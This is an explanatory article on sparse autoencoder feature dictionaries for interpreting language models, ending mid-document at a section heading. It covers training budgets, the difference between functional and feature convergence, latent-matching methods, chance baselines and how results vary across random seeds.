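# How training budget and convergence of feature dictionaries change interpretability conclusions

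## What is a feature dictionary, and when has it finished training?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Researchers study the network's activations, which are the lists of numbers that a layer produces for each token (a word or piece of a word). A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in the space of those activations, and a weighted sum of a few of these directions comes close to any given activation. Researchers inspect the directions one at a time, describe each one briefly, and draw conclusions about the model, for instance that it has an internal signal for Chinese text.

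Most dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and runs for as long as the analyst chooses. Neither the seed nor the stopping point is a property of the model under study, so a conclusion that changes with either one is partly about the dictionary.

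### Why researchers do not simply read neurons

Interpreting a neuron, a single coordinate of a layer, by looking at the texts that activate it works badly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. This property is called polysemanticity, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives it as a central motivation for SAEs. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as representing far more features than it has neurons by encoding them in overlapping directions. Under this hypothesis, a feature has no neuron of its own, and to recover the directions, a dictionary needs more entries than the activation has coordinates.

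A latent is an entry in the dictionary, and a feature is the property of the model that the latent is supposed to represent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) distinguishes the two, but many papers call both "features", which implies that every latent represents a real property of the model.

### One activation, encoded and decoded

For an activation $x$, an SAE with $M$ latents computes

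$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ gives one latent a score. The selection rule $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the survivors are the coefficients $z$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's decoder direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions in proportion to their coefficients. $M$ is the width of the dictionary. Training lowers the average of a loss,

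$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(z),$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and $S$ penalises activity among the latents. Some selection rules need no penalty.

A toy dictionary with two coordinates and three latents shows the steps. Let the activation be $x = (1.7,\ 1.6)$ and $b_{dec}$ be zero.

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Score | Decoder direction |
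|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.1 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 2.1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

If the rule keeps positive scores, latents 1 and 3 stay active, and the reconstruction is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.76, 1.68). The squared error is 0.01. A penalty of λ = 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients adds 0.26, so the loss is 0.27.

Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the total squared reconstruction error to the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean, with both totals taken over many activations. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to measure how much the language model's prediction loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the activation inside the model.

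Four selection rules recur in this literature. The oldest is ReLU, which keeps every positive score, as in the toy case. It relies on an L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients, to limit how many are positive. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that this penalty also shrinks every positive coefficient toward zero. The paper instead uses TopK, which keeps the k largest scores for each token and needs no penalty. With k = 1, the toy dictionary keeps only latent 3, and the squared error rises to 0.20.

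BatchTopK applies the same cut to a whole batch, so the number of active latents per activation is k only on average. Suppose the batch also contains a second activation, with scores 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. With k = 1, BatchTopK keeps the two largest scores across both activations. These are 2.1 and 0.5, which both belong to the first activation, so the second has no active latents.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves any score above it unchanged. Training penalizes L0, the number of active latents, which varies from token to token. Reconstruction scores are hard to compare across activation rules unless the average L0 is the same. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) report an explained variance of 0.763 for JumpReLU and 0.680 for BatchTopK. But JumpReLU had about 100 active latents and BatchTopK had 32, so they don't attribute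 the higher score to the activation rule.

### How a latent gets its label

A trained latent is a row and a column of numbers, so researchers have to infer its meaning from the texts that activate it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's paper on its suite of dictionaries for its own models, describes the automatic method. Researchers collect passages in which the latent activates strongly, then ask a stronger language model for a short description of what they share.

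Researchers test a label with a classification task. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the label and a shuffled list of sequences, only some of which activate the latent, and the model has to pick out those that do. The model's accuracy is the label's detection score. SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs, includes a test of this type called AutoInterp.

A latent's label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to a label that covered every use of "stop". The same can happen in a detection test. If ten passages activate the latent and ten others are random text without the word, the broad label gets all twenty right. If five of the non-activating passages contained "stop", it would get only fifteen right. The result depends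 on which non-activating passages the tester chose, and the test doesn't involve a second dictionary.

### What "trained longer" can mean

"Training budget" can refer to several quantities. Here it means the total number of activations shown to the SAE, counting repeats, written $N$. The number of unique activations is $U$, so the number of passes over the data is $N/U$. Dividing $N$ by the batch size gives the number of optimizer steps, or updates to the weights. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 12,207 updates on batches of 4,096, for a total of 49,999,872 tokens.

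These numbers can vary independently. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), the baselines make one pass over 1 billion tokens and the proposed method makes two passes over the same tokens, which doubles $N$ but leaves $U$ unchanged. Koriagin and colleagues varied $U$ while holding $N$ at 128 million, training dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on Llama-3.1 8B. Explained variance was 0.580 with 1 million unique activations, each shown 128 times, and 0.639 with 128 million, each shown once.

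They summarise the exchange rate between fresh and repeated data as an effective number of activations,

$$N_{eff} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = N/U - 1,$$

where $R$ counts the repeats and $R^*$ is a fitted constant. While $R$ is far below $R^*$, a repeat is worth nearly as much as a new activation. Far above it, further passes add almost nothing. In their fit $R^*$ falls as the dictionary widens, by about half for a fourfold increase in width, so wide dictionaries tire of old data sooner. The question has a practical side, since 8 billion stored activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes by Lieberum and colleagues' count.

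Some studies don't clearly separate the amount of training data from the number of optimization steps. Ghosh and colleagues compare budgets from 5 million to 500 million activations and use each activation once, but they also write that they hold the number of steps fixed. These statements are hard to reconcile at their constant batch size of 2,048, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If they did use each activation only once, the smallest run ended before the sparsity penalty finished its 5,000-step warm-up. That run would then differ from the larger ones not only in data but also in having fewer updates and an unfinished schedule.

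### Budgets in use

Public suites of feature dictionaries differ widely in how long they were trained, and some were released without this information. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) lists what the releases for the small Pythia models disclose.

| Dictionaries | Width | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M, TopK (Li) | 32,768 | 8.2 billion tokens |
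| Pythia-70M-deduped, ReLU (Li) | 32,768 | 2 billion |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, TopK (Li) | 32,768 | none |
| Gemma 2 (Lieberum and colleagues) | 16,384 | 4 billion |
| Gemma 2 (Lieberum and colleagues) | 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 (Lieberum and colleagues) | about 1 million | 16 billion |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, May 2026 (*Qwen-Scope*) | 32K to 128K | none in its training section |
| Qwen3 instruction-tuned, June 2026 (He and colleagues) | 16K and 65K | 90% of a 10-billion-token sample |

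He and colleagues promised to release their weights later in the year. Their batch size is 20,480, so one pass over about 9 billion tokens would make some 440,000 updates. Lieberum and colleagues use a batch size of 4,096, so 8 billion tokens make almost 2 million updates, more than four times as many with less data.

Gao and colleagues exceeded this range, training a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The public suite *a bunch of matryoshka saes* fell below it, with 750 million tokens, and dictionaries made for a single study can be trained on far less data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 5 million activations, and *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) used 300,000 to 420,000 tokens per language.

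### Finished in which sense?

Gao and colleagues describe two stopping rules. The first is to aim for the lowest reconstruction error possible with a given amount of compute, whether or not the run has converged. They call this arguably unprincipled for SAEs, because researchers train them for their latents. The second is to train until the error stops falling, within some tolerance. The number of tokens this requires grew roughly as width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. If those exponents carried over to Gemma 2, a dictionary 64 times as wide would need 12 to 15 times the tokens, but the table shows it was trained on only four times as many. That would mean either the narrow Gemma dictionaries trained well past this point or the widest ones stopped short of it. The exponents come from other models and another selection rule, so we can't tell which from this comparison.

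Both rules are based on reconstruction. A dictionary has reached functional convergence when its reconstruction and benchmark scores stop changing with more training. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish this from feature convergence, in which independent runs learn the same individual latents. Researchers check for feature convergence by matching the latents of one run to those of another.

The loss includes the reconstruction error and the amount of activity, but no term for which latents are used to reconstruct an activation. A dictionary with a latent along (0.73, 0.69) would reconstruct the toy activation from that latent alone, with a coefficient of 2.33 and a loss of about 0.23 instead of 0.27. It might do worse on other activations. If the two dictionaries' average losses over billions of activations are equal, the loss favors neither set of directions.

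*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* shows how little we can conclude from a reconstruction score. Its dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B has 114,688 latents and was trained on fewer than four tokens per latent. Training ran "until convergence", which took 300 to 400 batches, so it ended before the learning rate's scheduled 1,000-batch warmup did. Explained variance on the first English task was still 0.9996. By that measure the dictionary had finished training, but explained variance doesn't measure whether any one of its latents would appear again in a second run.

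How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. A score for a whole dictionary, such as its explained variance or average detection score, requires only functional convergence, because the score would stay the same if every latent were replaced by another that worked equally well.

A feature-level claim rests on one latent or a few named ones. In a typical example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese while latent 6159 was highly active, and suppressing that latent removed the Chinese. This result is a fact about one direction in the model, and it holds regardless of what a second dictionary would contain. The claim that the model has a distinct unit for Chinese, and that latent 6159 is that unit, also requires feature convergence. Even feature convergence would not fully establish the claim, because a flaw in the method shared by all runs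 could produce the same latent every time.

Claims that a model lacks a feature need the most support. Failing to find a deception latent in a dictionary doesn't show that the model has no deception feature. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and the training data may never have contained the feature. If a feature occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance that $U$ unique activations include no instance of it is $(1-p)^U$, according to Koriagin and colleagues. For a feature on one token in ten million and a sample of 5 million, that is 61%. Real tokens come in connected passages, so occurrences cluster and the chance of missing them all is higher. More passes over the same data cannot supply the missing instance. Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, because ten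 runs on the same narrow sample will all lack the same latent.

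## How do researchers decide that two dictionaries hold the same feature?

Before comparing two dictionaries, researchers have to decide which latent to compare with which, because latent 6159 in one dictionary has no special connection to latent 6159 in another. The reconstruction is a sum, and the order of its terms doesn't matter, so training doesn't favor any particular position for a given direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) illustrates this with a shuffled copy of an SAE, in which the encoder rows and decoder columns are reordered in the same way. The copy computes the same function as the original, although its weights may look very different.

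Researchers usually compare the directions of two features by cosine similarity, which ignores length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

### Two ways to pair latents

Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
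| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in dictionary A with the latent in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and A3 is paired with B3. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so every latent in A appears to have a counterpart. When the matching starts from B, B2 appears to have no counterpart, because its closest latent, A2, has a cosine similarity of only 0.50.

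One-to-one matching uses each latent once and picks the pairing with the largest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.20. A2 and B2 have a similarity of only 0.50, so only two matches exceed 0.7. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would lower the total to 2.05. Trying every pairing is infeasible with thousands of latents, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows as the cube of the number of latents.

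The two methods measure different things about A2. Nearest-neighbour matching finds a latent in B with a similar direction. But B has no second latent to pair with A2, so a claim based on A that the model has two distinct units there would not hold if B were used instead.

One-to-one matching maximises the total cosine similarity, not the number of close pairs, so it can miss a close pair. Suppose latent A in one dictionary has cosines of 0.72 and 0.65 with latents C and D in another, while latent B has cosines of 0.68 and 0.10 with the same two. The highest total comes from pairing A with D (0.65) and B with C (0.68). Neither pair exceeds 0.7, although pairing A with C would have given 0.72.

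These differences are small on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that both methods matched essentially the same share of latents. Most latents kept their nearest neighbour, and the exceptions were those whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the sets of latents that each method counted as matched. They found an overlap of 0.978, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either.

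Computing time therefore often determines which matching method researchers use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for one Hungarian matching of two dictionaries with 65,536 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries in their main experiment and used nearest neighbours.

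These checks compared dictionaries of equal width. When the widths differ, one-to-one matching always leaves some latents of the wider dictionary unmatched, however similar the dictionaries are.

### When a match counts

Every latent gets a partner under either method, so researchers also need a rule for when the partner is close enough. The strictest rule in common use comes from Paulo and Belrose. Write $e_i$ for the encoder row of latent $i$, $d_i$ for its decoder direction, and $e'_j$ and $d'_j$ for those of latent $j$ in the second dictionary. They compute two one-to-one matchings,

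$$\pi_{enc} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos(e_i, e'_{\pi(i)}), \qquad \pi_{dec} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}).$$

Latent $i$ is shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. The second matching matters because the encoder and decoder start as copies of each other but can diverge during training.

The 0.7 cutoff comes from the data. In a pair of dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained on one block of Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings gave a latent the same partner and 0.33 where they gave it different ones. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, a cutoff of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents on which the matchings disagree. The cosines also form a high cluster and a low one, so a cutoff between them is less arbitrary than it would be on a smooth distribution.

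A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for a match. It allows two directions to be about 46 degrees apart, with slightly more than half of one direction's squared length orthogonal to the other. Matching is also not transitive. If latents in runs B and C each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same latent in run A, their cosine with each other can be as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02. Runs B and C would then both count as containing the latent from run A, even though their own matching latents are nearly orthogonal to each other.

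A threshold also discards information. With a cutoff of 0.7, similarities of 0.71 and 0.99 both count as matches, while 0.69 does not. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cutoff, fewer latents counted as stable and more as unstable for every SAE type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons between methods are thus more reliable than any single percentage. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve differential equations, instead reports the mean and median cosine along with the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the shared-latent count and a looser measure, the fraction of latents whose nearest neighbour has a similarity above 0.7.

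Song and colleagues avoid the cutoff by averaging. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), for two dictionaries with $M$ latents each, is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\right|.$$

In the toy table it is 2.20 / 3 = 0.73. With more than two runs, they average it over all pairs of runs.

An average can hide large differences between latents. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a partner at 0.80, or that four-fifths have one at 0.95 and the rest have one at 0.20. Someone relying on a single latent needs to know which. Song and colleagues make the same point about rare latents and break their scores down by how often a latent activates. In one pair of TopK dictionaries, the mean cosine was 0.96 for the 33 most frequent latents and 0.51 for the 127 rarest, which are too few to affect the overall average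 much.

The formula takes an absolute value because Song and colleagues treat two dictionaries as equivalent even if some directions have flipped sign. That convention comes from methods whose coefficients can be negative. In an SAE whose coefficients are never negative, latents along $d$ and $-d$ push the reconstruction in opposite directions, but PW-MCC would still score them as identical.

Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each latent. They pick one run as the anchor and check how many of $N$ other runs contain a direction close to a given latent $i$:

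$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{p}_i$ estimates the reappearance probability. They call a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most four.

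The estimate is much coarser with few runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, mostly used three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. If the runs are independent, a latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass that test 49% of the time. They repeated their main analysis with five seeds, where the same latent would pass 24% of the time.

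Reappearance probability also has the weakness of nearest-neighbour matching, because two latents in the anchor run can be matched to the same latent in another run. It compares only decoder directions, so a latent can count as reappearing even if its encoder row is different.

The share of latents that are stable also depends on which latents the researcher includes in the total. In Lim and colleagues' runs with 256 active latents per token, only 21% of the dictionary activated often enough to analyse. Stable latents made up 3.4% of the whole dictionary but about 16% of that active part.

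### What chance would produce

To interpret an average cosine, researchers need to know what two unrelated dictionaries would score. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A nearest-neighbour search takes the largest of $F$ such values, where $F$ is the number of latents. The largest of $F$ roughly normal values lies about $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean, so

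$$\text{best cosine by chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.19, or about 0.18 with the next correction term. The estimate depends much more on the dimension than on the number of latents. Quadrupling the number of latents raises the uncorrected estimate only to 0.21, while reducing the dimension to 128 raises it to 0.39.

In 512 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is nearly 16 standard deviations from zero, so random directions essentially never cross that threshold. An average cosine has no such cutoff, so chance similarity can raise it, especially in small experiments. Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on synthetic data built from 16 known directions in eight dimensions. TopK dictionaries recovered the true directions with a mean absolute cosine of 0.97 and ReLU dictionaries with 0.63, and agreement between runs tracked recovery in both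 cases. But in eight dimensions, a random direction's best absolute cosine among 16 others is typically about 0.68. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat, but not enough to make 0.63 clearly better than chance.

An early research post, *Sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, found that the low cluster of best cosines, those below 0.5, closely resembled the distribution from random dictionaries. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M dictionaries, latents on which the two matchings disagreed had an average cosine of 0.33, twice the chance level of about 0.16 given by the formula. Those latents have no proper counterpart in the other dictionary, but their directions are not random with respect to it.

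Two studies from 2026 included the random baseline in their measure of agreement. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated the expected best cosine between random directions, which was within 0.03% of the measured values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and then reported agreement as a multiple of that baseline. For TopK dictionaries on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the mean best cosine levelled off at 0.73 after long training, or 2.44 times chance. For Pythia-410M, the multiples were 4.3 to 4.7.

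The Pythia dictionaries had the larger multiple of chance but the lower cosine, so the multiple alone doesn't show that they agreed more closely, which is a reason to report both numbers. The arithmetic model has 128 dimensions and a chance level of about 0.30, so even perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and Liu's widest dictionary for it had at most ten times as many features. The formula puts that dictionary's chance level at 0.134 or lower, so 4.7 times chance is a cosine of at most 0.63.

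*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (also circulated as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*) gives each agreement score its own random baseline, because one-to-one and nearest-neighbour averages have different chance levels. It also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent, because each run appears in several pairs. With five runs, one odd run affects four of the ten scores.

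Its main result is that dictionaries trained with little compute on a stored set of activations reached functional convergence without feature convergence. Their reconstruction looked converged, but their decoder agreement was within 1.5% of the random baseline.

One weakness of random directions as a comparison is that a learned dictionary isn't spread evenly over all directions. Lim and colleagues therefore rotated one of their two dictionaries at random, which keeps the angles between its directions but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No latent in a rotated dictionary had a match above 0.7.

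A rotation still doesn't show whether two runs agree because of what the model learned or because the same kind of SAE was trained on the same kind of text. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, so the procedure and the text alone don't produce the agreement they found on the trained model.

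### Agreement that comes from the setup

None of these baselines helps if two runs begin from the same initial weights. Suppose that in both runs a latent ends training with a cosine of 0.84 to its starting direction, but the two runs move it in unrelated directions. The cosine between the two final directions is then about 0.84² = 0.71, so the pair passes the threshold although the runs learned nothing in common.

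Benchmark scores might not reveal how far a dictionary's directions moved during training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, and others whose encoder or decoder was frozen. These restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. A good score is therefore no evidence that the directions moved far, though the result doesn't establish that ordinary training leaves them near their start.

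Shared initial weights may have affected published work. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A 2024 study by Balagansky and colleagues had used these dictionaries to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

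Researchers can check whether two dictionaries shared starting weights by counting the matched latents that have the same position in both. If the starting weights were unrelated, one-to-one matching would produce about one such pair, whatever the dictionaries' width. Hundreds of such pairs would suggest a common start.

To isolate the effect of initialisation, Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all varied the initial weights but trained every run on the same activations in the same order. Another team repeating the work would probably also change the order, and perhaps the text. Lim and colleagues think that a shared order likely makes dictionaries easier to match. If so, the agreement rates in these studies are higher than a fully independent repetition would give, but none of the three measured by how much.

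### Do matched latents activate together?

Two latents can have the same decoder direction and still respond to different inputs, because that direction only determines what a latent adds once it is active. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) built an extreme case from SAEs trained on image models by keeping every decoder direction and moving the encoder rows to different latents. Each latent then matched its original with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but across 640 pairs, removing one from the model never had nearly the same effect as removing the other.

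PW-MCC and reappearance probability would both give these shuffled dictionaries a perfect score. The shared-latent rule would detect the shuffling, because matching latents by encoder would produce different pairs than matching them by decoder. But even latents with matching encoder rows can activate differently, because activation also depends on a latent's bias and, under TopK, on the scores of all the other latents.

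Li's formula shows how direction and activation combine. For two matched latents, let $c$ be the cosine of their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of their coefficients across many tokens, and $r$ the overall size of the second latent's coefficients relative to the first's. The squared difference between what the two latents add to the activations, as a fraction of what the first adds, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

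The error is zero only when $c$, $\rho$ and $r$ all equal 1. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.95 and coefficients of equal size, but a coefficient cosine of only 0.5, have an error of 1.05, which is worse than the error of 1 from leaving the second latent out. At the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$, two latents that activate identically still have an error of 0.6. Li counted a match as successful only if the error was at most 0.25, which requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.875 when $r$ is 1.

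For latents that pass the direction test in ordinary TopK dictionaries, activations usually agree too. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of each stable latent with those of its best match in another run, using 1.31 million tokens of text. The median correlation was 0.90 with 64 or 128 active latents per token. It was at most 0.03 for the second-best match and for the nearest neighbour within the same dictionary. This is good evidence that the matching found real counterparts and not just nearby directions. However, the test covered only latents that had already matched in both other runs, and the median could be high even if some pairs agreed poorly.

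Across whole dictionaries, however, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* found that longer training raised decoder agreement while activation agreement lagged behind. A rising decoder score can therefore overstate how much two dictionaries have converged in behaviour. The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to learned structure. Liu, for example, saw it spike briefly after resetting dead latents.

Comparing decoder directions can also understate how much two dictionaries agree. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries whose decoder directions have only a few nonzero coordinates. A direction with 50 nonzero entries out of 512 cannot have a cosine above $\sqrt{50/512} \approx 0.31$ with a direction spread evenly over all 512, even if both latents activate on exactly the same tokens. The paper therefore also compares which inputs activate each latent.

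Researchers have no single standard for agreement in activations either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the overlap between the sets of inputs on which matched latents are active, and separately the error between their coefficients. If two latents each activate on 100 tokens and share 60 of them, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. Overlap doesn't account for how strongly the latents activate. Correlation does, but a few very large activations can dominate it.

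All of these checks need enough text for the latent to activate. Lim and colleagues required at least 100 activations in their 1.31 million tokens, which excludes any latent that activates on fewer than about one token in 13,000.

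## How much changes when only the random seed changes?

When researchers change only the seed, the share of latents that reappear ranges from under 2% to more than 90% across experiments. Part of this range reflects real differences between dictionaries, and part comes from how each team counts reappearing latents.

Before 2025, Leask and colleagues and Braun and colleagues found that GPT-2 dictionaries trained with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose later found far less overlap. They point out that the earlier dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK.

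### The main experiments

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward network (MLP) in Pythia-160M. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training data. Under their shared-latent rule, two runs with different seeds had 42% of their latents in common. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

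Both numbers are the same in the January 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2026. EleutherAI reported 53% in an earlier blog post for what appears to be the same Pythia setup and rule, and the paper does not explain the drop to 42%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more Pythia dictionaries. About 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other runs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have had no counterpart. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. If 35% almost never recur, the other 65% must match about 65% of the time to produce the 42% average.

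The share of unmatched latents fell slowly with more runs. A power law with a constant term fitted the decline significantly better than one without. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched regardless of the number of runs, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 runs to estimate the probability that each latent reappears when only the random seed changes. They trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on 1 billion tokens each. The activations came from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The mean probability of reappearance was about 0.75.

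They report that 52% of latents in this setup are stable, recurring in nearly every run, and 10% are unstable, recurring in almost none. The other 38% are spread over the middle nine-tenths of the scale, and must reappear about 60% of the time on average for the overall mean to be 0.75. Latents are therefore concentrated at the two ends, but more of them lie in between than you would expect from their description of two groups with relatively few latents between them.

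A single extra run can reveal a lot about whether a particular latent is stable. Before that run, a randomly chosen latent has a 10% chance of being unstable. Unstable latents have a match in the second run at most 5% of the time, so a match cuts that chance to under 1% (0.098 × 0.05 / 0.75) and raises the chance that the latent is stable from 52% to almost 70%. These numbers apply only to dictionaries like the ones in this experiment.

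Song and colleagues trained each configuration three times on layer 8 of Pythia-160M's residual stream, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. Their best TopK configuration reached a PW-MCC of 0.82. The best on Gemma 2 2B was 0.79, with a wider dictionary and two runs.

| Study | Model and site | Width | k | Tokens | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | not given | 8 billion | 9 | 42% shared between two runs |
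| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | not given | not given | 2 | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | 16,384 | 64 | 1 billion | 96 | mean reappearance 0.75 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | 16,384 | 20 | 500 million | 3 | PW-MCC 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 65,536 | 80 | 500 million | 2 | PW-MCC 0.79 |
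| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream, layer 3 | 8,192 | 64 | 1 billion | 3 | 64% matched in both other runs |
| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* | Pythia-70M, residual stream, layer 3 | 16,384 | 40 to 320 | not given | 3 | under 2% shared |

### Why the results cannot be ranked

One pair of dictionaries could produce three numbers almost as far apart as 42%, 0.75 and 0.82, so these figures do not by themselves indicate low, medium and high agreement. Suppose 45% of latents have partners with encoder and decoder cosines of 0.95. Another 25% have decoder cosines of 0.75 but encoder cosines of only 0.60, and the remaining 30% have decoder cosines of 0.40. The shared-latent rule gives 45%, counting decoder cosines above 0.7, as Gerasimov and colleagues do, gives 70%, and PW-MCC is 0.735.

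Song and colleagues report how many matched pairs fall in each range of cosines for their Pythia dictionaries, which allows a rough estimate of the share above 0.7. About 83% of the pairs have a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can exceed 0.7. At least 54% must exceed 0.7 for the average cosine to reach 0.82. Gerasimov and colleagues' mean of 0.75 (75%) lies between these bounds, so the two teams may have found similar levels of agreement.

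The 42% from Paulo and Belrose could still reflect lower agreement between seeds. But they also used a stricter rule for counting agreement, a dictionary twice as wide and a different site in the model, and no published comparison separates the effects of these differences.

The two Pythia-70M experiments are harder to reconcile. They used the same layer and ordinary TopK dictionaries, yet one found 64% and the other under 2%. The stricter rule in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* can't explain the gap, because the paper's looser nearest-neighbour measure also gave less than 10%. The mean best cosine was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

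Training length is the most likely reason. The paper gives no token count for these runs, and Lim and colleagues' dictionaries agreed far less at 50 million tokens than at 1 billion. Inactive latents may also contribute. The paper counts a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. All 16,384 latents met this threshold at k = 40, so some of those counted as alive may never activate.

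### Sparsity, width, depth and model size

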